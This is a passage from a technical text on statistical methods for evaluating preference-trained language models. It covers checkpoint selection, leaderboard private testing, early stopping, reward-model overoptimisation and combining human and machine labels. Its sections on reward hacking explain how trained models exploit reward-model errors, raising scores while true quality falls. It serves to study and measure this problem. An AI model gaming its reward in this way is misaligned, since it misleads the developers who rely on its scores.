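| 10 | 53.4% | 22% |
| 20 | 54.2% | 40% |
| 50 | 55.0% | 72% |

Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, and developers usually test them on the same prompts, so their results tend to be positively correlated. If the correlation between any two results were 0.5, the best of ten would average 52.4% instead of 53.4%.

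Checkpoints also differ in true quality, so choosing the one with the best result does help. Suppose that their true win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that sampling error raises the standard deviation of the observed win rates to 3 points. The best observed win rate among ten checkpoints then averages 54.6%. True differences account for only 4/9 of the variance, so on average only 4/9 of the winner's lead over the 50% average is real, and its expected true win rate is about 52.1%.

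A developer who planned the next test assuming a true win rate of 54.6% would collect about 920 comparisons for 80% power. With a true rate of 52.1%, that test would detect the improvement only about one time in four.

### Correction and confirmation

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten checkpoints, each gain must be significant at the one-sided 0.25% level. For 500 comparisons, this raises the required win rate from 54.4% to about 56.3%. Keeping 80% power for each checkpoint takes 1.7 times as many labels. The correction is valid whether or not the results are correlated, though it is stricter than necessary when they are.

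Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's and often finds more gains. For ten comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against the permitted error rate divided by ten, the next smallest against the rate divided by nine, and so on, stopping when a p-value exceeds its threshold. Kotawala calculated that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons of models multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11. Holm's method would require at most the same increase. With the Bonferroni correction, the number of comparisons with too few questions to detect the observed difference with 80% power rose from 11 to 14.

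Neither correction removes the inflation from the chosen checkpoint's win rate. To remove it, the developer has to choose the checkpoint with one set of labels and test it with another. The second test needs no correction because it has only one candidate. However, the developer must leave the first set of labels out of its result.

Confirming the best checkpoint on fresh data also usually takes fewer labels than testing every checkpoint. Testing all ten for a 55% win rate with the Bonferroni correction takes about 1,330 labels each, or 13,300 in total. Choosing the best with 500 labels each and then testing it on 785 fresh comparisons takes 5,785. This assumes that the first stage picks a checkpoint whose true win rate is at least 55%, which it may not.

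The second test also needs fresh prompts. A checkpoint can win partly because the first set of prompts happened to suit it, and new raters judging the same outputs would still tend to favor it. If labels on the same pair have a correlation of 0.46, as before, and the best of ten equal checkpoints won 53.4% of the first comparisons, it would win about 51.6% on average with new raters on the same pairs. Its expected win rate would return to 50% only on new prompts.

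Reusing a test set over many months creates the same problem more slowly. Each time the developer keeps a change because it did well on the same 500 prompts, the model becomes a little better suited to those particular prompts. A developer can keep one set for everyday decisions and a second set, used once, for the claim it publishes. *MLToolBench* avoided choosing among checkpoints and seeds by evaluating the final checkpoint of every run and reporting every seed.

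### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this kind of selection had distorted Chatbot Arena. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The website let companies test unreleased models under anonymous names and publish only the score of the version they released. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

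They also tried it themselves by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, because 17 points is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. But a company that can publish either score still benefits from the noise. If each score has a standard error of about 11 points, publishing the higher of the two raises the expected score by about 6 points.

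The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a weak basis for an estimate, and they describe it inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The leaderboard's operators objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose. The operators used real voting data to simulate testing 50 identical versions, with 3,000 votes each, and found a gain of about 11 points.

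A rough calculation supports the operators' figure for identical versions. Near an even win rate, 3,000 untied votes give a standard error of about 6.3 points on the Elo scale, and the best of 50 identical versions would gain about 2.25 times that, or 14 points. A lead of 11 points corresponds to a win rate of 51.6%, which is small but larger than the gap between many neighbours on the leaderboard. If a company's versions really differ, private testing can raise its score by much more. The operators argue that this extra gain isn't a distortion, because the company releases a better model. This is a fair defence of the published score as a measure of the released model, but it doesn't address the complaint that companies with more private tests had more chances to find a version that suits Arena's voters.

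The operators also argued that the bias disappears as new users vote on the released model. If the score combines old and new votes, the bias shrinks gradually. For example, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 earlier ones would reduce an 11-point inflation to about 6.6 points. Basing the published score only on votes cast after release would remove the bias at once. In their reply, the operators promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would label the released model's score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, still lets companies test multiple versions. It marks the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes".

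A small advantage can matter because the lead at the top of a leaderboard may be very small. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that reversing three of 57,477 Arena votes, or removing five, changed which model came first. This is a worst case because they searched for the most influential votes, and changing a similar number at random hardly affected the overall ranking. But it shows that the top two models in that dataset were practically tied.

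Companies can also raise their scores by training on Arena's data. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model judge, so the result does not measure the gain on the live leaderboard. The result still shows how much training on data from the same source as a test can raise a score.

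### Stopping when the result looks good

A developer who checks the p-value after every batch of labels and stops once it falls below 0.05 is more likely to mistake chance for a gain. If two models are equal and the developer checks at ten evenly spaced points, the probability of finding at least one significant difference is about 19%, not 5%, and it rises with more checks. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated a ranking of six equally accurate models and examined it 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulations. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that with unlimited data, the developer would be certain to find a significant difference between equal models eventually.

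*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that peeking may be hard to detect from the data alone. A report of 560 wins in 1,000 comparisons looks the same whether the developer planned 1,000 or stopped there because the result had just become convincing.

A simple remedy is Pocock's method, in which the developer fixes the number of looks in advance and uses the same stricter p-value cut-off at each. For five evenly spaced looks, a cut-off of about 0.016 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The maximum sample is then about 23% larger than for a single test with the same power, but the developer can often stop earlier.

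### A test for any stopping time

Anytime-valid tests let the developer look after every comparison and stop for any reason. Khosravi and Huo explain the idea with an imaginary gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets a fraction λ of it on each result. In a test of wins and losses, the gambler bets on the trained model, so a win multiplies the capital by 1 + λ and a loss by 1 − λ. After w wins and l losses, the capital is

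(1 + λ)ʷ (1 − λ)ˡ

If the models are equal, each bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the gambler plays. A capital of 40 is therefore evidence of a gain at the one-sided 2.5% level. A second gambler can bet on the baseline in the same way, and the total error rate is still at most 5%.

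Suppose λ is 0.5 and the trained model wins all of the first 15 comparisons except the third and the eighth.

| Comparisons so far | Wins and losses | Gambler's capital | Ordinary sign-test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 6 and 1 | 5.7 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 6 and 2 | 2.8 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 10 and 2 | 14.4 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 13 and 2 | 48.7 | 0.007 |

A developer who watched the ordinary p-value would stop after 12 comparisons. The gambler's capital passes 40 only after 15 comparisons, and the developer can then stop without raising the error rate.

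A stake of 0.5 suits only contests that one model wins by a wide margin. Capital grows fastest when the stake, λ, is twice the margin, so the best stake for a true win rate of 55% is 0.10. With that stake, capital shrinks in the long run if the true win rate is below about 52.5%, and the test may never detect a gain that small. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that the gambler may change the stake during the test, but only on the basis of past results. Khosravi and Huo instead average the capital of five gamblers with stakes from 0.03 to 0.5, so that the test does not depend on one guess about the margin.

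### What flexible stopping costs

If the true win rate is 55% and the stake is 0.10, the gambler needs about 750 comparisons on average to reach 40. That is slightly fewer than the 785 in a fixed test with 80% power, but some runs take much longer. For an 80% chance of success, the developer must be ready to collect about 1,060 comparisons. If the true win rate is 60%, the gambler needs only about 250 on average. Averaging over five stakes requires more comparisons, and the average could be as high as about 1,120 for a 55% win rate.

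A test that has to work for both very small and very large differences needs even more data. Kotawala found that anytime-valid testing multiplied the required number of questions by 2.15 on a benchmark with 12,032 questions. One pair of models differed by 1.88 points, with an ordinary p-value of 0.00006. Kotawala counted the pair as unresolved and wrote that the data failed to cross the stricter threshold, but the paper's numbers suggest that they did cross it. A factor of 2.15 implies a threshold of about 3.3 standard errors, and the observed difference is about 4.0. The benchmark does fall slightly short of the roughly 12,440 questions that anytime-valid testing would need for 80% power.

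Flexible stopping is therefore useful when the margin could be much larger than the smallest one that matters, or when labels arrive continuously. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* applies such tests to human preferences among many models at once, and directs new comparisons to those hardest to tell apart. For one comparison with a fixed budget, a single test at the end is simpler and usually has more power.

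*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian alternative, in which the developer stops when the estimate is precise enough. This is fairly safe for a win rate near 50%, because the width of the interval then depends almost entirely on the number of labels, not on which model is ahead. If the developer instead stops when a Bayesian interval excludes 50%, the interval keeps its Bayesian meaning, but the false-positive rate can exceed 5%.

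The validity of anytime-valid tests still depends on how the developer collects the labels. A test that bets on each comparison is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, whatever the earlier results. If one rater makes 100 comparisons in a row, the early results help predict the later ones, and the test can reject the null hypothesis even when raters overall have no preference. Betting once per rater, on that rater's average result, avoids this problem if the raters are independent. However, a test with ten raters then has only ten bets, so it will seldom be conclusive.

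The observed win rate is also too high, on average, when a test stops because of a gain. In the short example it was 13 out of 15, or 87%, and an ordinary Wilson interval around it would not have its stated coverage. The developer can instead report a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid at every look. This interval contains every possible win rate against which a gambler's bets have not yet reached the threshold.

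A developer who watches ten checkpoints and stops at the first success combines selection with early stopping. Dividing the error rate by ten to account for the selection raises the required capital from 40 to 400. A checkpoint that really is better then needs about 60% more comparisons on average to reach it. If all ten checkpoints come from one run, the result is evidence only about that run's models, because the developer has seen only one value of uⱼ.

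## What the reward model's own score can show

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, but a reward model can score a million outputs cheaply. Its average score nearly always rises during training, and with a million outputs the confidence interval around the gain is very narrow. That interval accounts for chance in which prompts and outputs the developer tested, but not for the reward model's own errors, which the language model may have learned to exploit.

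### Quality plus error

Write the score of an output as its true quality plus an error:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + e(x, y)

Here r is the score, u is true quality on the same scale, and e is positive when the reward model overrates the output. Averaging over each model's outputs and subtracting gives

measured gain = true gain + rise in average error

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this rise to separate errors that optimisation adds from errors that the baseline already had. An error that is the same for every output to a prompt cancels out of the measured gain, because both models answer the same prompts. Statistically, reward hacking is a bias in the measured gain that appears when training changes the average error.

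Training usually does change it. The ideal solution to the penalised objective, which Liu and colleagues derive, gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β). As the penalty β weakens and 1/β grows, the average error changes at a rate equal to the covariance between error and score among the outputs the model currently writes for a prompt:

Cov(e, r) = Var(e) + Cov(e, u)

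The variance of the reward model's error is never negative, so the average error rises unless the model underrates good outputs strongly enough to outweigh that variance. Average quality changes at the rate Var(u) + Cov(e, u), where u is an output's quality and e is the reward model's error. Quality starts to fall once the outputs that the reward model overrates most are bad enough to make this sum negative.

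*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs. The starting model writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their reward model scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the third output has a feature that raises its score without improving its quality. The score looks reliable on the starting model's outputs, where its correlation with quality is 0.88. The table shows the results of applying the formula for the ideal solution as the penalty weakens.

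| Penalty β | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The score rises from each row to the next, while quality rises and then falls far below its starting level. At a penalty of 0.04, the score understates the improvement in quality because the reward model gives quality only 60% of the correct weight. A developer who saw only the scores would choose the last model, which always writes the worst output.

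### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Suppose training has raised average quality by 0.10 and average error by 0.15, so the measured gain is 0.25 on average. Suppose also that the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. The table shows what happens as the developer scores both models on more prompts.

| Test prompts | Typical 95% interval | Chance that it contains the true gain |
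|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.14 to 0.64 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 68% |
| 400 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.19 to 0.31 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.23 to 0.27 | Practically none |

With 25 prompts, the interval is wide enough that it usually contains the true gain despite the bias, but with 1,000 prompts it almost never does. Scoring more prompts does not reduce the bias of 0.15, which is about as large as the standard error of an unbiased measurement on 44 prompts. If the true gain were zero, the same rise in error would make the measured gain statistically significant in 99.7% of tests with 1,000 prompts.

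The inflated score can also lead a developer to plan too small a human test. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 0.25 on every prompt implies a win rate of 56.2%, which takes about 510 comparisons to detect with 80% power. The true difference of 0.10 implies a win rate of only 52.5%, which takes about 3,100. With 510 comparisons, the developer would have about a 20% chance of detecting the true gain.

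### Why fresh prompts do not help

One fitted reward model produces every score, so all the scores share whatever mistakes it learned from its training comparisons, even if the test prompts are independent. The scores therefore form a single cluster, and resampling the prompts cannot show how the gain would differ if the reward model had been trained on different comparisons.

Shared error alone would not favour the trained model more often than the baseline. Training created a larger problem because it selected the model by this error, so the language model learned to write whatever the reward model overrates. Fresh human comparisons remove the inflation from picking the best of several checkpoints, but scoring responses to new prompts with the old reward model does not remove the bias from training.

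Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case in which the reward model's score rises without any real improvement. For each prompt, the system generates n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose ten outputs are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.54 × 0.5, or 0.77, so the measured gain is 0.77 although the true gain is zero. A new batch of prompts would show about the same gain, because the system picks the most overrated output for each prompt.

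### The gold reward experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton traced how a reward model's score diverges from true quality. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of human raters and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against them. At every stage they could compare the smaller model's score with the gold score.

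They measured the amount of optimisation by the drift D, the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the new model's outputs, also known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n sampling, D is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n. The gold reward, measured from the starting model's average, followed two curves:

Best-of-n: √D (a − b√D)

Reinforcement learning: √D (a − b log √D)

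The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (a drift of about 6), then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000 (a drift of about 10).

Setting each curve's derivative to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at √D = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that value. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at √D = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that value. The learned score keeps rising past both points. The two scores diverge well before the peak, because the gold reward rises more slowly than the learned score from early on.

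Ordinary noise can explain that early gap. If quality (u) and error (e) are independent and normally distributed, the share of any score gain that is real is Var(u)/[Var(u) + Var(e)]. When the error variance is half the quality variance, two thirds of the gain is real. But under these assumptions quality always rises with the score, so such noise cannot explain the later fall in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better within the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

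Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, more data gave higher gold scores and a smaller gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes through the same data did not help.

The experiment leaves out mistakes that human raters share, because the gold model defines true quality. It also used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality with methods such as direct preference optimisation, which do not use a separate reward model.

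### Measurements from 2026

Recent studies find the same divergence with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) and tested them on a separate medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 the training measure had risen to 72% and its lead over the gold score had widened from 29 to 44 points, implying a gold score of about 28%. On a science benchmark the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

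In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 early in training, between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger test of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and corrected only four. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation for such a lopsided split. The trained model's answers also looked more professional, because they were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

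One medical model lost about 3 points from its peak, while the legal model lost 43 points of accuracy from its starting level. The size of the loss depends on the reward, the task and how long training continues, so these results don't provide a standard way to estimate the true gain from a score gain.

### What the training comparisons determine

Although the score gain can mislead, the training comparisons do support confidence intervals for some reward differences. Suppose the reward model is linear, r = θ · φ(x, y), where φ lists k features of an output and θ gives their weights. For two outputs with feature difference v, the difference in scores is θ · v. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression, which gives the approximate 95% interval

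θ̂ · v ± 1.96 √(vᵀ I⁻¹ v / n)

where θ̂ is the estimate from n comparisons and the matrix I is the average information per comparison. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives intervals that allow for differences between raters, which make the estimated variance larger. *RewardUQ* (2026) examines reward models that give upper and lower bounds with each score.

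The width of the interval depends on both the number of training comparisons and whether they varied in the way the two outputs differ. Suppose 9,900 comparisons are between outputs that differ only in accuracy and 100 are between outputs that differ only in length. If each difference is one unit and the choices are close to even, the standard error of a weight is about 2/√n, where n is the number of comparisons that vary that feature. This gives 0.02 for accuracy and 0.20 for length. If preference training then makes answers five units longer, uncertainty about the length weight alone adds a standard error of 1.0 to the measured gain. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons would hardly reveal this, because only 1% of them involve length.

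Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, put coverage into a general bound. With high probability, the error in a reward difference is at most a constant times

√(k/n) × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ is the average of vvᵀ over the training comparisons. The first factor shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The second is large when few of them varied in the direction v, and more comparisons of the same kind leave it unchanged.

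Zhu and colleagues also constructed a case in which adding comparisons never fixes the trained model. Four outputs have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All the comparisons are between the first two outputs, except one between the second and the third. In that one, a rater picks the worse output about 27% of the time. When that happens, the reward model gives a positive weight to a feature shared by the first two outputs, and training chooses one of them over the fourth, a loss of at least 1.0 in true reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons there are. Their remedy, called pessimism, is to rank outputs by the lower end of a confidence interval. In this example, the loss then shrinks towards zero as comparisons are added.

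The guarantee is weaker for the neural networks that developers use. When the reward is a nonlinear function of the parameters, the bound of Zhu and colleagues has a term that does not vanish even with unlimited data. The error itself may still shrink to zero, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Even with good coverage, gains grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the largest attainable gain in true reward is proportional to

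√min{log M, D}

where M is the number of training comparisons and D is the permitted drift. Whichever is smaller sets the limit, so extra drift is useful only if there are enough comparisons to support it. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of drift. At 100,000 comparisons, doubling the number raises the theoretical ceiling by only a few per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested this prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A formula with log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact law. Growth was still slow when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. However, the researchers used the gold reward to find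 each peak, so a developer who sees only the learned score would not know when to stop optimizing.

### Why an interval fails for outputs found by search

The interval for a reward difference is valid for a pair of outputs chosen before anyone sees the fitted scores. An optimiser chooses outputs using those scores, so the intervals can be wrong for nearly every output that training favours. Suppose 1,000 outputs are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent, each with a standard error of 1. Ordinary 95% intervals then contain the true reward for about 950 of them. But the highest-scoring output has an error of about 3.2 on average, and its interval almost always excludes the true reward.

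A valid interval for the winner must hold for all the outputs that training could have found. For a linear reward model, Scheffé's method, a standard correction for this problem, replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with one that depends on the number of features. For LLaMA 7B, an open language model with 4,096 features, the multiplier is about 65. This makes the interval 33 times as wide, and restoring the original width would take about 1,100 times as many training comparisons. This is a worst case, because training cannot reach every combination of features, but it is difficult to find out which combinations it can reach.

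*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends on the reward model's accuracy among the best outputs, not on its average accuracy. A developer checking a reward model should therefore test it on high-scoring outputs from the optimised model, where its mistakes do most harm.

### A second reward model

A developer can set aside some of the training comparisons and use them to fit a second reward model, which is used only for evaluation. Training does not select for this second model's accidental errors, so they should not systematically favour the trained model. Errors that both reward models share still favour it. These can arise if both learned the same habit from raters, or if both lacked comparisons of the same kind of output.

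In the earlier example, training raised the average error by 0.15. Suppose 60% of the error variance is common to both reward models, the rest is independent, and all the components are normally distributed. Training then raises each component in proportion to its variance, so the common part rises by 0.09. The second model would measure a gain of 0.19, which is closer to the truth than the first model's 0.25 but still almost twice the true gain of 0.10.

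Disagreement between the two scores is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different scores to the outputs of optimised models. Optimising against one reward model did not improve the score from another trained on the same data. Separate comparisons, different raters and a different underlying language model should all make the second score more independent.

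### Ensembles

Another defence is to average several reward models and train against the average. If m models have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the error variance by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

The formula for labels that share a rater also applies to reward models. If the correlation between models is ρ = 0.6, averaging five of them reduces the variance to 68% of a single model's, and adding more can't reduce it below 60%.

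Experiments have found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs rather than differing only in fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models reduces hacking, but notes that developers often fine-tune all the members from one base model, which tends to make their errors correlated.

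The average correlation may also understate the risk, because an optimiser searches for outputs on which all the ensemble's members fail together. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all of them fail at once. Subtracting a penalty when members disagree also misses these shared failures. The penalty discourages outputs that only some members overrate, but when all of them make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to penalise.

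### Drift penalties

Pessimism is hard to calculate for a neural network, so Zhu and colleagues offer the drift penalty as a practical substitute. The proof by Aouad and colleagues also shows how large the bias can be for a given drift D. If errors on the starting model's outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average error can rise by at most s√(2D). With s = 0.5 and D = 2, the limit is 1.0, so at least 0.2 of a measured gain of 1.2 would be real.

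A developer can seldom use this bound, because estimating s requires a measure of true quality. Rare outputs with very large errors, such as the third output in the small example, also break the assumption of normality. Wahi similarly argues that a developer cannot rank two methods' vulnerability by distance alone, because a small change can exploit a flaw close to the starting model and a large one can move towards outputs that the evaluator judges correctly. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy had fallen to 33% when the logged drift was only about 0.007.

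Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model's drift from its starting point worked much like stopping training early. At the same drift, the penalty raised the reward model's score but produced no measurable gain in the gold reward, although they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. A penalty can therefore limit the damage, but a rising score under a penalty is still not evidence of a true gain.

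### Fresh human comparisons

New human comparisons of the trained model's outputs with the baseline's avoid both failures of independence, because the judgements do not come from the fitted reward model and training could not select for their sampling errors. They measure what raters prefer, although the trained model may have learned to exploit human habits of judgement that the reward model picked up. Since human labels are expensive, a developer may want to use a modest number of them to correct a large set of machine scores.

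New comparisons can also retrain the reward model on the outputs that fooled it. If a developer divides the same total distance √D into k rounds, with a new reward model in each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final gold reward rises by

b√D log k

Each further round helps less, since going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a model and its evaluator can also develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

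Comparisons used for retraining become training comparisons, so the developer needs another set to test the result.

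## Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

A model judge or a reward model can compare thousands of pairs of outputs for the price of a few human comparisons. Its judgments can be badly wrong, but a developer can have people judge a random subset of the pairs and use the difference between the human and machine judgments to correct the estimate from the rest. The corrected estimate measures what the raters prefer, with less uncertainty than the human comparisons alone. The gain in precision depends on how closely the machine's judgments match the raters' choices, and so far it has usually been modest.

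### Judges without a correction

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* also used language models to judge the stories that its seven readers compared. The models rated each story from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the story with the higher average won the pair. In an earlier check on older stories, this judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings. On the new stories, the judge chose the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), while the readers gave that model 55.2% of their votes.

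If the 60 pairs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the judge's win rate would run from 91% to 99.7%. A developer who relied on the judge would report an overwhelming preference that the readers did not have.

Part of the gap could arise because the judge gives one verdict per pair. Like a large majority vote, this can turn a 55 to 45 split on every pair into a win rate near 100%. But it cannot explain the disagreement over stories by two DeepSeek models, where readers gave the reasoning model only 42.9% of their votes but the judge chose it in 19 of 20 pairs. The judge tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but the DeepSeek stories hardly differed in sentence length, so the cause is unclear.

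Model judges also favour their own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight language models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being shown which model wrote each one. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the least biased judge. Because this method compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, a model can't appear biased merely by writing better answers. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so the bias probably comes from a shared style or shared ideas about good answers. A developer who uses the trained model or a closely related one as the judge should expect a similar bias.

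### The corrected estimate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for correcting machine predictions with a small set of human labels. It requires no assumptions about how the machine works or how accurate it is. For a win rate, it has three steps:

1. The machine judges every pair of outputs.
2. Raters judge a random subset of n pairs, leaving N pairs with only a machine verdict.
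3. The developer takes the machine's win rate on the N pairs and adds the difference between the raters' and the machine's win rates on the n pairs.

Let H be 1 if a rater prefers the trained model's output and 0 otherwise, and let M be the machine's verdict on the same scale. Write H̄ and M̄ for their averages on the n pairs, and M̄′ for the machine's average on the other N. The estimate is

M̄′ + (H̄ − M̄)

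Raters judged a random subset, so M̄′ and M̄ have the same expected value. They cancel on average, leaving the raters' true win rate, however biased the machine labels are.

The two machine averages also bring their own sampling error, which can outweigh the benefit if the machine is inaccurate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the machine a weight c:

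H̄ + c(M̄′ − M̄)

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the machine. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Its variance is

(1/n) × [Var(H) − 2c Cov(H, M) + c²(1 + n/N) Var(M)]

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best weight:

c = Cov(H, M) / [(1 + n/N) Var(M)]

With this weight, the variance becomes

(Var(H)/n) × [1 − r² × N/(n + N)]

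where r is the correlation between the human and machine verdicts (not a reward score, as in earlier formulas). With unlimited machine verdicts, the factor in brackets is 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the human labels. If N is nine times n, the developer gets 90% of the possible saving. In practice, the developer estimates c from the same human labels, which adds a small bias that is usually negligible.

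### An example with 10,000 pairs

Suppose a reward model labels 10,000 pairs, and raters label a random 500 of them. On those 500, both labels favor the trained model in 240 pairs and the baseline in 160. In 30 pairs, only the raters' label favors the trained model, and in 70, only the reward model's label does. The trained model's win rate is therefore 270/500, or 54%, by the raters' labels and 310/500, or 62%, by the reward model's. On the other 9,500 pairs, its win rate by the reward model's labels is 63%.

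The correlation is 0.60 and the best weight is 0.59. The combined estimate is 54% + 0.59 × (63% − 62%), or 54.6%. This is slightly above the raters' 54% because the machine's verdicts suggest that the 500 pairs happened to be a little unfavourable to the trained model.

| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 63.0% | 0.5 | 62.0% to 64.0% |
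| Raters alone | 54.0% | 2.2 | 49.6% to 58.4% |
| Combined, weight 1 | 55.0% | 2.0 | 51.0% to 59.0% |
| Combined, best weight | 54.6% | 1.8 | 51.0% to 58.1% |
| Error-rate correction | 55.7% | 3.1 | 49.7% to 61.8% |

The machine's interval is the narrowest, but it lies entirely above the raters' interval. With the best weight, the 500 human labels are as informative as 760 would be on their own, and the result becomes statistically significant.

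The last row uses an older method from medical statistics, the Rogan–Gladen correction. It estimates how often the machine is right when raters prefer the trained model (q₁ = 240/270) and when they prefer the baseline (q₀ = 160/230). It then solves for the win rate that would produce the machine's overall rate, m:

(m + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Dividing by the denominator, which is 0.58 here, magnifies any sampling error in the numerator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this correction has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference, even when the latter uses a weight of 1. It also proves that, for win-or-lose verdicts and large samples, no method using the same data is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

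### How agreement limits the saving

If the raters and the machine each choose the two models about equally often, r is 2A − 1, where A is the share of pairs on which they agree. The table shows how many human comparisons are needed to detect a 55% win rate with 80% power, given unlimited machine verdicts. Without machine verdicts, the test needs 785 human comparisons.
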